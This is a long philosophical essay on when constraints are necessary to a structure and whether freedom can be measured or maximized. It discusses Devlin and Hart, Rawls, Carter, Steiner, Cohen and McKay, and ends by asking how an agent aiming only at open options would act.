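Ignorance can also preserve constraints that nobody needs. Bostrom and colleagues showed that their problem also occurs in reverse when any one person can block an initiative, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can with a veto. If all 1,000 drivers had to agree before the council lifted the ban on fishing from the parapet, the most anxious driver would decide, and the ban would probably stay.

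## When is a constraint necessary to a structure?

A council that knew which constraints its bridge needed could keep the weight limit and drop the fishing ban without risking the deck, but it can't learn which ones those are from the numbered argument. If "necessary constraint" just means one that a structure can't lose without collapsing, premise 4 is true by definition, and nobody could use that definition to identify a necessary constraint before the collapse. But an engineer who says the bridge will fall without a 20-tonne limit is making a claim about steel and lorries that could be false.

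### Necessary for what, against what and for how long

A usable definition has to specify a function, a range of disturbances and a span of time. A constraint is necessary to a structure if the structure would keep performing the function throughout that time with the constraint in place, whichever disturbance occurred, but would fail under at least one of them without it. The structure must fail in that case even if everything else is free to respond to the loss of the constraint as it normally would.

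The answer can change with each of these details, even for one rule on one bridge. In the table below, the deck collapses after about a year of use by overweight lorries.

| Function | Disturbances | Time | Is the 20-tonne limit necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying light traffic | Lorries of up to 40 tonnes use the nearby roads | 30 years | Yes |
| Carrying light traffic | No vehicle in the district weighs more than 15 tonnes | 30 years | No |
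| Carrying light traffic | Lorries of up to 40 tonnes use the nearby roads | One month | No |
| Marking the boundary between two parishes | Lorries of up to 40 tonnes use the nearby roads | 30 years | No, because the ruins would mark it too |

When the constraint is a rule, the disturbances include whatever people would do without it. A town could repeal a law against drinking battery acid with hardly any deaths as a result, because few people would drink it anyway.

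A constraint can also be necessary to a structure that makes people less free. A slave plantation can't last without guards, but someone who wants to maximize freedom has no reason to preserve the plantation.

### Rules that create an activity

Chess needs its rules in a different way than a bridge needs its weight limit. John Rawls explained the difference in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955). Some rules summarize earlier decisions. Someone might decide not to tell a dying man who asks what his illness is, and then adopt this as a rule for similar cases. The illness, the question and the answer would all exist without the rule. Other rules define a practice. Anyone can throw a ball, run or swing a piece of wood without the rules of baseball, but nobody can steal a base or strike out without them.

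Rawls thought this changes what a person can sensibly ask. A batter can argue that baseball would be a better game if everyone had four strikes. But if he asks for a fourth strike just this once, because it would be best on the whole, people will assume he is joking.

In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle distinguished constitutive rules, which define an activity, from regulative rules, which govern behaviour that exists anyway. Table manners are regulative, since people would eat without them. Constitutive rules often have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, signing a document in front of witnesses counts as making a will. The bridge's weight limit is regulative, because people can drive lorries whether or not the council sets one.

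A constitutive rule is logically necessary to its activity, but breaking it once doesn't end the activity. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Foul Play* mocks the idea that a team can't win by cheating because a cheat isn't really playing. Thierry Henry handled the ball in the match that kept Ireland out of the 2010 World Cup, and France still won. Football would disappear if players stopped treating its rules as binding, but it easily survives a lot of cheating. How much it can survive is an empirical question, and premise 4 is wrong that every breach of a necessary constraint amounts to a collapse.

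An activity that loses a constitutive rule sometimes disappears only in name. Until the late fifteenth century, the queen in chess could move only one square diagonally. When players gave it its modern long-range moves, they either changed chess or replaced it with another game, depending on how strictly one defines chess. Either way, they still had a game to play. For someone counting options, losing an activity matters less if a similar one replaces it.

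Physical constraints differ from both kinds of rule because they don't depend on anyone accepting them. Gravity helps hold the deck on its piers, and a vandal who can saw through a steel beam still can't remove gravity. Premise 3 can't literally be true of constraints like gravity. Nobody can break them, so even an agent with unlimited permission can't threaten them.

### Constraints that maintain each other

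The clearest support for the premise that structures have necessary constraints comes from living things. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, distinguish processes in an organism, such as chemical reactions, from the constraints that act on them. A constraint must affect how a process goes without being changed by it, but only over the time the process takes. Blood vessels, for example, constrain the movement of oxygen. They channel it to the neighbourhood of every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse, and they keep their shape while it travels from the lungs, though they change over longer periods.

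Whether a constraint seems to limit an organism or enable it also depends on the time scale. An enzyme usually speeds up a reaction that was already possible, but the reaction might take centuries without it. Montévil and Mossio therefore describe constraints as mostly limiting over very long times and as enabling over the short times that matter to a living thing. Similarly, people could cross to the far bank of a river without a bridge by walking around its source, but the walk would be too long for an ordinary trip to market.

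Constraints wear out, and one constraint depends on another if the second guides the process that makes or repairs the first. An enzyme depends on the ribosomes that assemble it and on the messenger RNA that specifies its sequence. A set of constraints has closure if each member depends directly on another member and helps to make or repair another member. The set must also not divide into two closed sets. A slope guides a ball that rolls down it, but the ball does nothing to make or repair the slope, so the two do not form a closed set.

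Closure doesn't make an organism self-sufficient, because matter and energy still have to flow through it. Zwick (2015), in *Freedom as a Natural Phenomenon*, describes this as a bargain in which a living system keeps replacing its parts, so it doesn't depend on any particular piece of matter, but it depends completely on the flow.

If the constraints in an organism formed a ring, with each supported by exactly one other, losing any one of them would eventually bring down all the others, though it might take a while. Human red blood cells live about four months, so a person whose bone marrow stops making them can still carry oxygen for weeks. Real organisms are more like a web than a ring. Many constraints depend on the cell membrane, the ribosomes or the blood vessels, so losing one of these is usually much worse than losing a constraint that supports little else.

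Montévil and Mossio accept that a change in one function can threaten the whole system and may break it up, but they stress that organisms lose some functions and acquire others while remaining closed. Without any constraints, a body would be a collection of unconnected reactions with virtually no chance of coordinating in time to keep it alive. Closure is therefore good evidence that organisms need constraints, but it doesn't imply that they need exactly the ones they have.

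Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, allow that ecosystems might have closure but consider it highly unlikely beyond biology. Anyone who compares a country to a body therefore needs separate evidence that the country's rules maintain each other.

### A bridge on three piers

Suppose the bridge rests on three piers and can stand on any two. If the council asks an engineer about each pier separately, she will correctly answer that the bridge doesn't need it. But if the council removes any two piers because of these answers, the bridge will fall. The bridge needs at least two piers, even though it doesn't need any particular one.

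Removing one pier makes each of the others necessary, although nobody has touched them. Drivers notice no difference and may conclude that the bridge doesn't need its piers. Whoever removes the second pier will probably get all the blame, even though the first person did the same thing.

Testing constraints one at a time would never reveal this danger. A town with 100 rules could suspend each of them separately in 100 trials, but it would need 4,950 to test every pair and 161,700 to test every group of three. A maximizer who safely breaks one constraint after another may be using up the redundant ones.

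A spare pier still makes the bridge less likely to fall. Suppose each pier has a 1% chance of failing each year, independently of the others, and the council replaces any failed pier before the next year. With three piers, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is about 0.03%. With two piers, the bridge falls if either fails, and the chance of that is about 2%, or 67 times as high. If the disturbances include a flood that carries away one pier, the bridge needs all three to be sure of surviving it; otherwise, it can do without any one of them. Spare piers help less when the same flood is likely to undermine them all.

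Another constraint may also take over after one is lost. When someone donates a kidney, the remaining one grows and does much of the missing kidney's work. If the council repealed the weight limit, insurers might refuse to cover lorries above 20 tonnes, and their owners would keep them off the bridge. Unlike a spare pier, which is already in place, a substitute may need time to take effect. If the insurers needed two years to change their policies, the deck could collapse first, but the bridge might survive if the council announced the repeal two years in advance.

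Saving the bridge requires some constraint that keeps heavy lorries off it. Replacing one such constraint with another can save the bridge without making anybody freer. The lorry driver still can't both cross and keep his business, although he now has to deal with an insurer instead of the council.

Extra constraints can be dangerous too. Zwick describes the law of requisite variety, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's principle that a system needs a sufficient variety of responses to regulate itself against disturbances. If the council banned all closures of the bridge, nobody could close it for urgent repairs.

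### Does a society need a shared morality?

In 1957 the Wolfenden Report recommended that Britain stop treating homosexual acts between consenting adults in private as a crime. It argued that the law must leave some private morality and immorality alone. Devlin (1959), an English judge, disputed this principle in *The Enforcement of Morals*, though he gave no opinion on the recommendation. He began with existing law, under which a victim's request to die is no defense to murder. Devlin inferred that the law protects individual victims and also moral principles on which society rests, such as the sanctity of life.

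He then argued that a society is held together by shared ideas, including ideas about how its members should behave. England had adopted monogamy because it was Christian, but the practice remained because it was "built into the house in which we live" and couldn't be removed without bringing the house down. A polygamist who wanted to live in the house had to accept it as it was. Devlin thought societies disintegrate from within more often than they are broken by outside pressure, and that the loosening of moral bonds is often the first stage. He concluded that a society may use the law to protect its morality, just as it uses the law against treason.

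Devlin rejected any theoretical limit on this power. A man who gets drunk at home every night may harm only himself, but Devlin asked what society would be like if a quarter or half of the population did the same. In practice, though, he wanted lawmakers to tolerate as much individual freedom as is consistent with the integrity of society, respect privacy as far as possible, and be slow to act on new moral questions, because people's indignation may fade within a generation.

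The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered Devlin in an article in 1959 and at greater length in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). He agreed that every society needs some shared morality, but argued that Devlin had moved from this to a much stronger claim about the morality a society happens to have. If Devlin meant that private departures from accepted sexual morality cause societies to collapse, he had given no evidence for this empirical claim. Hart thought it deserved no more respect than the Emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. If Devlin meant instead that a society is identical with its current morality, then no society could ever change its moral views, because any change would by definition replace it with a different society. Hart thought a change in morality was more like a peaceful amendment to a constitution than the violent overthrow of a government.

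Hart held that a society needs enough shared morality to function, but not necessarily any particular part of the morality it has. His position resembles the engineer's report on the three piers. He thought that rules against violence are necessary because people are vulnerable, roughly equal in strength and only somewhat altruistic. In a 1958 article he imagined people with shells like giant land crabs, who couldn't hurt one another and could take their food from the air. They would have little need for rules against killing or theft because, in the terms of the definition, different disturbances would threaten them.

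Devlin's historical examples also count against him. He noted that the English had once regarded heresy as destructive of society but now considered a man's religion his private affair. In 1675 a chief justice declared that calling religion a cheat dissolved the obligations that preserve civil society. In 1908 another judge said that people were free to teach what they pleased about religion, though not about morals. English judges had been confident that society needed shared religious belief, but it survived without it. Devlin could reply that a common morality had replaced a common religion in holding society together, but then other ideas might replace sexual morality in the same way.

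Devlin's best answer was to make a weaker claim. According to *Legislating Morality* (2012), he held that immoral acts, like treason, are of a type that can weaken or destroy society even when a particular act does no damage. A single act of treason may achieve nothing, yet no government promises to ignore treason. In a note to the 1965 reprint of his lecture, he answered the charge that he had redefined society. He compared a society to a game, which can't exist without rules. Whether players who change the rules are still playing the same game depends on how much they change them.

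The answer works against anyone who infers that a kind of act is safe because one instance was harmless, as the person who removes the first pier does. Devlin's drunkards show how a private habit might matter once enough people share it. He also needed to show only that the law may sometimes intervene, not that every breach is dangerous. But almost any kind of behaviour could damage a society if enough people took it up. If everyone became a monk, there would be no next generation, yet few people would use that to justify suppressing monasteries by law. To justify a restriction, Devlin would need evidence that the behaviour was likely to spread far enough to do serious harm. His comparison with a game concedes much of what Hart wanted, since players can change many rules and still have a game.

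His argument is stronger if he was defending institutions such as marriage and property. Nobody can commit adultery where there is no marriage, or steal where nobody owns anything. But this makes the rules necessary only to those institutions, and a society might replace one form of marriage with another, as chess players replaced the old queen. Hart also denied that a society may do whatever it needs to survive. If it is devoted mainly to persecuting a minority, it might be better for it to disintegrate.

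The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis* distinguishes Devlin's argument from a conservative one that Hart also discussed. On the conservative view, a majority may use the law to protect a way of life because they value it, even if society wouldn't collapse without that protection. Someone whose only goal is freedom can't use that argument, since it appeals to other values.

Parliament decriminalized private homosexual acts between adults in England and Wales in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law* mention that Devlin had publicly joined other law lords in supporting reform two years earlier. He evidently didn't think society would collapse without the ban.

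### False necessity

The Brazilian philosopher and politician Roberto Unger doubts most claims that a society needs the arrangements it has. In *False Necessity* (1987), he criticizes theories, including Marxism, that divide history into a few social systems, such as feudalism and capitalism, and treat each as a package that people must keep or replace whole. Unger argues that people can change these systems piece by piece, and that many small changes can add up to a different kind of society.

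Unger thought people often confuse a general idea with the form it takes in their own country. A market economy requires some way for many people to produce and trade on their own initiative, but this doesn't settle who should own capital or on what terms. He proposed that a public fund could lend capital to teams of producers for limited periods, in place of permanent private ownership. If that worked, permanent private ownership would be one of several arrangements that could support a market economy.

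Existing arrangements can also seem necessary because people have adapted to them. Banks lend against houses, couples plan their retirement around a pension, and lawyers spend years learning a particular code. Abolishing any of these arrangements overnight would cause damage even if a society could have done without them from the start or could replace them gradually.

Unger's case is stronger as a warning than as a guide to which constraints people can safely remove. His proposal for capital is possible on paper, but showing that a constraint is unnecessary requires evidence that the alternative would work under the disturbances it is likely to face.

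Unger thought people couldn't live without structures, but he wanted institutions that make structures easy to revise, so that change would no longer require a war or an economic crisis. Such institutions need constraints that protect people's ability to make further changes. If a majority can silence its opponents, they can't propose the next revision. Unger's programme therefore included rights that protect individuals from oppression by public or private power. Some constitutions go further and forbid the amendment of certain clauses.

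### Evidence before a collapse

The most convincing evidence that a constraint is necessary is an explanation of what it does, together with measurements that fit the explanation. An engineer can find out whether a bridge needs its piers without destroying it. If three piers share the load equally and one fails, the load on each of the others rises by 50%, from a third of the total to half. Drivers would see no change, but an instrument on either remaining pier would detect the increase immediately, and the engineer could compare the new load with the pier's strength.

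Societies have no instrument as good as that, but people sometimes work harder to compensate for a lost constraint before anything collapses. If a town stops enforcing the law against burglary, break-ins may hardly rise because householders buy stronger doors and hire guards. Someone who counted only burglaries would miss the strain. The extra spending suggests that the law was preventing burglaries, but it doesn't prove that the town would collapse without it.

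A council can also suspend a rule in one district for a limited time, provided it can restore the rule before any damage becomes permanent. Such a trial is most informative if it includes the disturbances the rule is supposed to guard against. A bridge that stands on two piers through a dry summer may still fall in the winter floods. A successful trial can also mislead if the rule in neighbouring districts keeps the problem away.

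A single society that lasts for centuries without monogamy disproves the claim that every society needs it. England might still need monogamy if another institution serves the same function in that society and has no counterpart in England. A useful comparison therefore has to establish what that institution is and whether people in England could introduce it in time. Societies that have removed a rule also provide evidence, but it is hard to separate the effect of that rule from everything else that changed in the same years.

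Hart returned to the problem of evidence in "Social Solidarity and the Enforcement of Morality" (1967). He suggested looking at societies that had disintegrated, to see whether their common morality changed first and whether that change helped to cause the disintegration. He warned that findings about small tribal societies might not apply to large industrial ones. He also distinguished two ways a society might lose its common morality. People might lose self-control in general, which could well make them more violent or dishonest, or they might divide into groups that disagree about sex while still agreeing about violence and honesty. Evidence that a society can't survive a general loss of self-control wouldn't show that it can't survive disagreement about sex.

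## Is there a greatest amount of freedom to aim at?

A council that knew exactly which constraints each structure needed would still have to decide which structures to keep. Suppose it can afford to maintain a bridge or a railway line, but not both. To choose by freedom alone, it has to know which would leave people freer. If "more freedom" has no definite meaning in such cases, the goal of maximizing freedom can't guide the council, whether or not that goal is self-defeating.

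A person who can do everything another can do, and something else as well, has more freedom of choice. The council can use this test, called set inclusion, to conclude that a town is less free if it loses its bridge and gains nothing. But the test rarely applies. Ten options can be combined into 1,023 different menus, which form about 523,000 pairs, and one menu contains the other in only about 11% of those pairs. The test can't rank the bridge against the railway, because each allows journeys that the other doesn't.

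### Counting options

The obvious way to compare the other menus is to count the options on them. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that counting follows from three plausible axioms:

1. *Indifference between no-choice situations.* Any two menus with only one option each give the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. *Strict monotonicity.* A menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
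3. *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

Suppose the possible options are a train, a blue car, a red car and a bicycle. The first axiom implies that the train alone gives as much freedom as the blue car alone. Independence implies that these two menus still tie if we add the red car to both, so a train and a red car give as much freedom as a blue car and a red car. We can swap one option at a time in this way to show that every menu of two ties with every other.

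Larger menus then give more freedom than smaller ones. By strict monotonicity, a train and a blue car give more freedom than a train alone. Adding the bicycle to both menus preserves the ranking, so a train, a blue car and a bicycle give more freedom than a train and a bicycle. Since all menus of two give equal freedom, any menu of three gives more freedom than any menu of two. Repeating these steps ranks all menus by their number of options.

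Pattanaik and Xu called this principle naive. Few people would agree that someone choosing between two colours of car has as much freedom as someone choosing between a car and a train. The principle also makes it easy to increase freedom by adding trivial options. It ranks a choice of one car in 100 colours above a choice of a car, a train and a bicycle, because the first has 100 options and the second has three. A council that maximized freedom by counting options would therefore close the railway if that let it offer more colours of car.

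### Giving weight to differences

Pattanaik and Xu blamed the axiom of independence. A red car adds little freedom for someone who already has a blue one, and much more for someone who has only a train. The natural repair is to have a new option add more freedom the more it differs from the options already available. Van Hees (2004) tested this idea in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* and found that it can lead to a contradiction.

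Suppose the options are holidays in Greece that last one, two, three or four weeks, and a new option's difference from a menu is its distance from the nearest option on that menu. Two menus, one with only the one-week holiday and the other with only the four-week holiday, start out tied. Both menus then gain the two-week and three-week holidays.

| Order of additions | After the first addition | After the second addition |
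|---|---|---|
| Three weeks, then two | {1, 3} beats {3, 4}, because 3 is further from 1 than from 4 | {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4} |
| Two weeks, then three | {2, 4} beats {1, 2}, because 2 is further from 4 than from 1 | {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 2, 3} |

In each row, the second holiday added is one week away from its nearest neighbour on both menus, so the menu that offered less freedom before the addition still offers less after it. The two final menus are the same in both rows, but their ranking is reversed, which is a contradiction. Measuring distance from the furthest option instead of the nearest also produces a contradiction.

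Some economists have measured freedom by how far apart the most different options are. Van Hees objects that this ignores the options in between. By this measure, people who may express only the two most extreme political opinions are as free to speak as people who may also express every moderate opinion.

These results don't rule out every measure of diversity. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, builds on one that avoids the contradiction by giving values to attributes, such as being fast, comfortable or cheap. A menu earns the value of an attribute if at least one of its options has it. A second colour of car then adds nothing unless colour is on the list. But someone has to draw up the list and decide what each attribute is worth, and a person who values only freedom has little basis for including speed and leaving out colour. (Empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's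 actions can determine what happens next, avoids such a list by comparing outcomes.)

Economists have also used people's preferences to decide which options matter. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes a simple version that values a menu only by its best option. A graduate who most wants to be an engineer then has as much freedom when engineering is the only career open to her as when she can choose from dozens. A better version allows for her uncertainty about what she will want. One menu gives her at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference she might have. But the more her preferences might vary, the closer this test comes to set inclusion, which ranks two menus only when one contains every option in the other and so leaves most menus unranked.

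Sher gives the example of a woman so loyal that she would never criticize her government. A ban on criticism would leave her no worse off by her own preferences, yet it seems to take away a freedom. Preferences can also adapt to what is available. Costella (2023) warns in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* that rankings based on preferences may then count the adaptation as a gain in freedom, which is the old problem of slaves who would count as free once they gave up their wishes.

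### Carter's measure

The political theorist Felix Oppenheim denied that overall freedom exists, since he doubted that anyone could weigh one person's freedom against a different freedom that someone else has. Ian Carter disagreed. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he proposed measuring an agent's freedom as the share of all conceivable combinations of compossible actions (actions the agent could perform together) that nobody prevents.

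Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, traces this measure to Hillel Steiner's formula F/(F + U), where F is the number of actions that nobody prevents a person from performing and U is the number that others prevent. If a woman is free to do eight things and others prevent her from doing two, her freedom is 8/10, or 80%.

It isn't obvious how to count actions. A driver who puts his arm out of the window also signals a turn, and perhaps annoys a cyclist. If each description counted as a separate action, there might be no end to them. Carter counted only the bodily movement, and gave it more weight the more space and time its foreseeable consequences would occupy. Clapping your hands counts for more if it would start an avalanche. He also divided space and time into small units, so the number of possible movements would be finite. When two actions have overlapping consequences,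 as when a man could fire the same shot with either hand, the overlap counts only once. Carter thought this would stop near-duplicates from adding much freedom, which would answer the objection about the hundred shades of paint.

Nobody could carry out this count in practice, and Carter suggested that a person's wealth and marketable skills could serve as a rough guide. A more serious problem for someone trying to maximize freedom is that a person's share can fall while their number of options rises. Suppose a new machine makes ten more actions possible for the woman with eight options, and the law prevents five of them. She now has 13 options, but her share drops from 80% to 65%. The machine is an improvement if the goal is the most options, but it makes things worse if the goal is the largest share.

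Weighting actions by their physical extent also gives odd results. Whispering a marriage proposal would count for much less than starting an avalanche, even if the proposal matters far more to the person making it. Carter accepted this because he wanted to measure people's freedom without first deciding which actions are worthwhile.

Carter thought the total amount of freedom mattered because freedom has value apart from the value of particular options. He compared it to money, which people can reasonably want before they know what they will spend it on. A person whose aims may change has a similar reason to want freedom in general. Carter also thought that a prisoner can be glad to be released without having anything specific in mind to do.

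Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, rejects the claim that freedom has this independent value. He argues that the claim leads to a "liberal repugnant conclusion": for any menu that includes worthwhile options, there is a larger menu of only worthless options that is better overall. Carter can partly answer this because his measure can never exceed 100%, so he could hold that even complete freedom is worth less than some particular options. Someone whose only goal is freedom can't give this answer and has to prefer a million pointless options to one worthwhile life whenever the million contain more freedom.

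### Traffic lights and religious liberty

Charles Taylor argued in "What's Wrong with Negative Liberty" (1979) that no purely quantitative measure could match our judgments about freedom. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Most Londoners didn't practise a religion regularly, but many had to stop at lights every day. If we counted only the number of restricted acts, Albania might come out as the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd because religion matters more than a short wait at a junction. He concluded that we can't compare amounts of freedom without judging which purposes are significant.

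Carter replied that a proper count would still favour Britain, because Albania restricted much more than religion. Its government stopped people from leaving the country, criticizing their leaders and forming independent associations. It also banned private cars, so the country hardly needed traffic lights.

Counting combinations of actions also makes a traffic light look less restrictive. Suppose a woman can do any combination of ten activities on a Sunday, including none, and one of the ten is going to church. She has 1,024 possible plans. A red light delays her by a minute but leaves almost all of them open, whereas a ban on going to church rules out the half that include it.

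But a ban on any one of the ten activities, even whistling, would also rule out half her plans. Carter could answer that religion is a large group of activities, such as meeting, teaching, publishing and building, which together take up much more space and time than whistling. That is plausible for religion as a whole, but less so for a single important act such as taking communion, which may take less time than whistling a tune.

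Suppose two countries were identical except that one banned communion and the other banned whistling, and that the second ban restricted slightly more action. Carter could say that people in the second country had slightly less freedom but had kept the more valuable part of it. This answer separates how much freedom people have from how much it is worth, and it is reasonable for someone who cares about both. But someone who cares only about the amount would have to choose the country that banned communion.

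### One bicycle and two riders

Measuring a group's freedom raises a further problem, since one person's freedom often limits someone else's. Sher quotes Jeremy Bentham's example of a man who ties his neighbour to a tree. A legislator who frees the neighbour has to take away some of the first man's liberty.

Steiner generalized from conflicts of this kind, concluding that people can redistribute freedom but never increase the total. To act, a person needs control of physical things, including the space to act in, and when one person controls a thing, nobody else does. Suppose Ann and Ben share a bicycle that either could ride during ten hours of daylight. If Ann has it for seven hours and Ben for three, Steiner's formula gives them 70% and 30% of the freedom to ride it. If they have it for five hours each, they get 50% each. The total is 100% however they divide the time.

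If Steiner is right, nobody can maximize the total freedom of a group, because every arrangement gives the same total. The numbered argument against maximizing freedom would also fail for groups, since nobody could reduce the total by trying to increase it. We could only choose how to distribute freedom, and Steiner argued for distributing it equally.

G. A. Cohen gave a counterexample in "Capitalism, Freedom and the Proletariat" (1979), where he mainly argued against the idea that private property simply protects freedom. He imagined two neighbours who each own tools that the other lacks. Under ordinary private ownership, neither is free to take the other's tools, even when they are idle. He then imagined a rule that lets each use the other's tools without asking, as long as the owner isn't using them and gets them back when he needs them. Cohen admitted that this rule takes some freedoms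 away, since an owner may have to fetch his own drill from next door and can no longer charge his neighbour for using it. But he thought access to more tools would probably outweigh these losses.

If one neighbour owns a drill, the other owns a ladder, and each uses his own tool one day in ten, private ownership lets each use one tool a day. Under Cohen's rule, each can use his own tool every day and his neighbour's on the nine days in ten when the neighbour isn't using it, or 1.9 tools a day on average.

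The disagreement is about how to count the freedom to use an idle ladder. Either neighbour could take it if he tried, so most people would say both are free to use it. Steiner tied freedom to control, and only one of them can control the ladder at a time. But a person can be free to do something even if others couldn't do it at the same moment. Anyone may be free to sit on an empty park bench too small for everyone. Steiner's claim is also hard to apply to things that people can use together. If two walkers can cross a bridge side by side, neither has to give up a crossing for the other to gain one.

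Cohen's rule may work less well when people expect shortages. In one of Sher's examples, a group shares a bicycle, and there is a one-in-six chance that somebody else will want it when Ann does. If nobody hoarded the bicycle, Ann could rely on it five-sixths of the time. But people who think they may want it soon keep it in their rooms, so she can rely on it only two-thirds of the time. The amount of freedom a rule produces therefore depends on how people respond to it.

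Even if the total can grow, it may not be the right thing to aim at. Suppose one policy gives Ann nine units of freedom and Ben one, while another gives them four each. The first produces a larger total, but the second does more for whoever has least. In *Freedom and its Distribution*, Schmidt (2013) rejects aiming only at maximizing a society's freedom, only at equal freedom, or only at enough freedom for everyone. He defends a principle that combines maximization with fairness, but fairness is a value other than freedom. A person who wants "the most freedom for everyone" has to choose a way of adding up people's freedom, and can't choose it by asking which way produces the most freedom, because the answer depends on the method used.

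### Rawls gives up "the most extensive" liberty

Rawls ran into these difficulties with the first principle of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which gave each person an equal right to "the most extensive total system of equal basic liberties" compatible with a similar system for all. His list of basic liberties included freedom of speech, freedom of conscience, the vote and the right to hold personal property. He thought a society could limit one of these only for the sake of liberty, and his example was the rules of order in a debate. If everyone may speak whenever they like, nobody can have a useful discussion, so each participant accepts limits on when to speak.

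H. L. A. Hart objected in "Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority" (1973) that rules of debate don't make liberty more extensive. They take away the liberty to interrupt and protect the liberty to be heard, and we approve of the exchange because being heard is more valuable to people who want to discuss something. Similarly, a society that lets landowners exclude strangers gives up some freedom of movement for the sake of private land. Hart thought people could settle such conflicts only by deciding what the liberties were worth.

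The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a more basic objection in "The Most Extensive Liberty" (1980). She argued that no single set of liberties is the most extensive. Different sets can each be complete, meaning that adding any other liberty would create a conflict, and we have no neutral way to tell which set is larger.

Suppose a village has to choose between letting people walk across all private gardens and letting owners keep them out. Each option gives people a liberty that the other doesn't. Counting liberties doesn't settle which option gives more freedom, because the total depends on how finely we divide them. The right to walk across 500 gardens could count as one liberty or 500, and the right to exclude people could count as one liberty or as a separate one for each person an owner might turn away.

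Rawls accepted that his wording needed to change. In "The Basic Liberties and Their Priority" (1982), he replaced the most extensive system with "a fully adequate scheme" of equal basic liberties, and said it was not meant to maximize anything. He now chose the liberties by asking what people need to develop and use two capacities, a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. Freedom of speech is included because people need it to judge whether their society is just. On this view, limiting interruptions in a debate is justified because it makes speech serve that purpose better, whether or not it gives people more liberty in total.

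With this change, Rawls conceded that the amount of liberty doesn't settle which liberties people should have when liberties conflict. He had to give up little, because he had never made freedom his only value. His 1971 principle already protected a list of particular liberties, and he continued to give them priority over economic gains.

### Moral theories based on freedom

The New Zealand philosopher Daniel McKay has tried to build a whole moral theory on freedom. It is a form of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. The first version, in *Freedom consequentialism* (McKay 2013), replaced the happiness that utilitarians try to increase with the protection of freedom. *In defence of freedom consequentialism* (McKay 2017) defines freedom as the ability of persons to understand and make their own choices.

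McKay's online introduction to the theory, *10k philosophy challenge*, limits freedom to choices that belong to a person, meaning choices about his own mind, body and property. Without that limit, a thief's choice to take a car would count as much as the owner's choice to keep it. The source of an obstacle doesn't matter. A tiger or a virus that kills someone takes away the same choice as a murderer.

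McKay's theory does imply a greatest amount of freedom. Acquiring more possessions doesn't make a person freer in the sense that matters to McKay, so freedom is complete once everyone can understand and make the choices that belong to them. For the same reason, the theory rarely requires people to maximize. It requires them to avoid making things worse and to do a certain amount of good, which depends on how much good needs doing, how much they can do and how many others can help. They must maximize only when every available act is bad.

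McKay still needs a way to compare losses of freedom. He gives the example of choosing between a drug that saves one life every ten years and one that restores the sight of five people in the same time. Counting choices would make a person's freedom over his arm no more important than his freedom over his cheese grater. An objective ranking of freedoms would avoid that, but McKay knows of no way to discover one, and it wouldn't be enough to work out how many people's sight is worth one life. He also rejects treating lesser freedoms as parts of greater ones, because he can't say how large a part each would be. Nor does he trust moral intuitions enough to rely on them.

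McKay prefers to ask the people affected which freedoms they would rather lose. If everyone would accept up to a 20% risk of death to have their sight restored, one life is worth the sight of five people. But this method gives conflicting answers when people disagree. Suppose the dying patient would accept a risk of only 10%, while the blind patients would accept 25%. By the dying patient's standard, a life is worth the sight of ten people, so the money should go to the drug that saves him. By the blind patients' standard, a life is worth the sight of four, so the money should go to the drug that restores the sight of five. McKay doesn't think a majority can settle this, because one person's preferences have no bearing on how much another person's freedom matters.

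He described the theory as "a tiger without teeth" until someone solves this problem, and offered a prize of 10,000 New Zealand dollars for a solution. In the abstract of a July 2026 talk, McKay (2026) claimed to show that freedom can be weighed well enough for the theory to work, but the abstract doesn't explain how. Any formula for an AI system that adds up the power of different people needs a similar method of comparison.

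The theory also depends on knowing what belongs to whom, which McKay admits is hard to establish in the case of property. If Cohen's neighbours own their tools privately, a man who borrows an idle ladder without asking violates its owner's freedom. If they hold their tools in common, a neighbour who refuses to let him use the ladder violates his freedom. The neighbours can't use McKay's measure to decide which system gives them more freedom, because they have to settle who owns the tools before they can apply it.

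Autonomy consequentialists aim to maximize autonomy, people's ability to shape their own lives, which is closer to positive freedom. Shaping one's own life requires real alternatives, so they have a good reason to ignore the hundred shades of paint. Joseph Raz, a philosopher who valued autonomy but wasn't a consequentialist of this kind, thought autonomy requires an adequate range of options rather than the largest possible number.

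People who aim to maximize autonomy have to compare one person's autonomy with another's. David Cummiskey faced this problem in *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996), where he argued that people should promote the conditions that rational agents need and put these ahead of happiness. He accepted that this could justify sacrificing one person to save several others. That comparison is fairly simple, because death ends each person's ability to choose. It is much harder to say how many people would have to gain a slightly wider choice of career to make up for one person's year in prison.

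## What does an agent do if freedom of action is its only aim?

An agent that counts only its own freedom doesn't have to compare one person's choices with another's. The usual objection to its goal is that the agent will never do anything, because every choice rules out the alternatives. A woman who takes a job in Oslo can't spend the same year working in Lima, and she can keep both offers open only by accepting neither. If she wants nothing except open options, she will never choose. Total freedom would then be an incoherent goal, because an agent could keep all its possible futures open only by making sure that nothing ever happened.

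### Does keeping options open mean doing nothing?

This objection depends on waiting removing no options and choosing adding none. Usually neither is true. Both employers will hire someone else by the spring, and a year in either job may lead to others. In chess, a player who hasn't moved yet has 20 legal moves. If she advances her king's pawn two squares and her opponent does the same, she has 29. If she refuses to move, she loses when her time runs out, so a player who wanted the widest choice of moves would play.

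The objection does hold for options that don't expire. Suppose a man has a gift voucher that never expires and is good for any one item in a department store. If he spends it on a kettle, he gives up a choice among thousands of items for one that lets him do very little he couldn't do before. If he wants only options, he will never spend the voucher.

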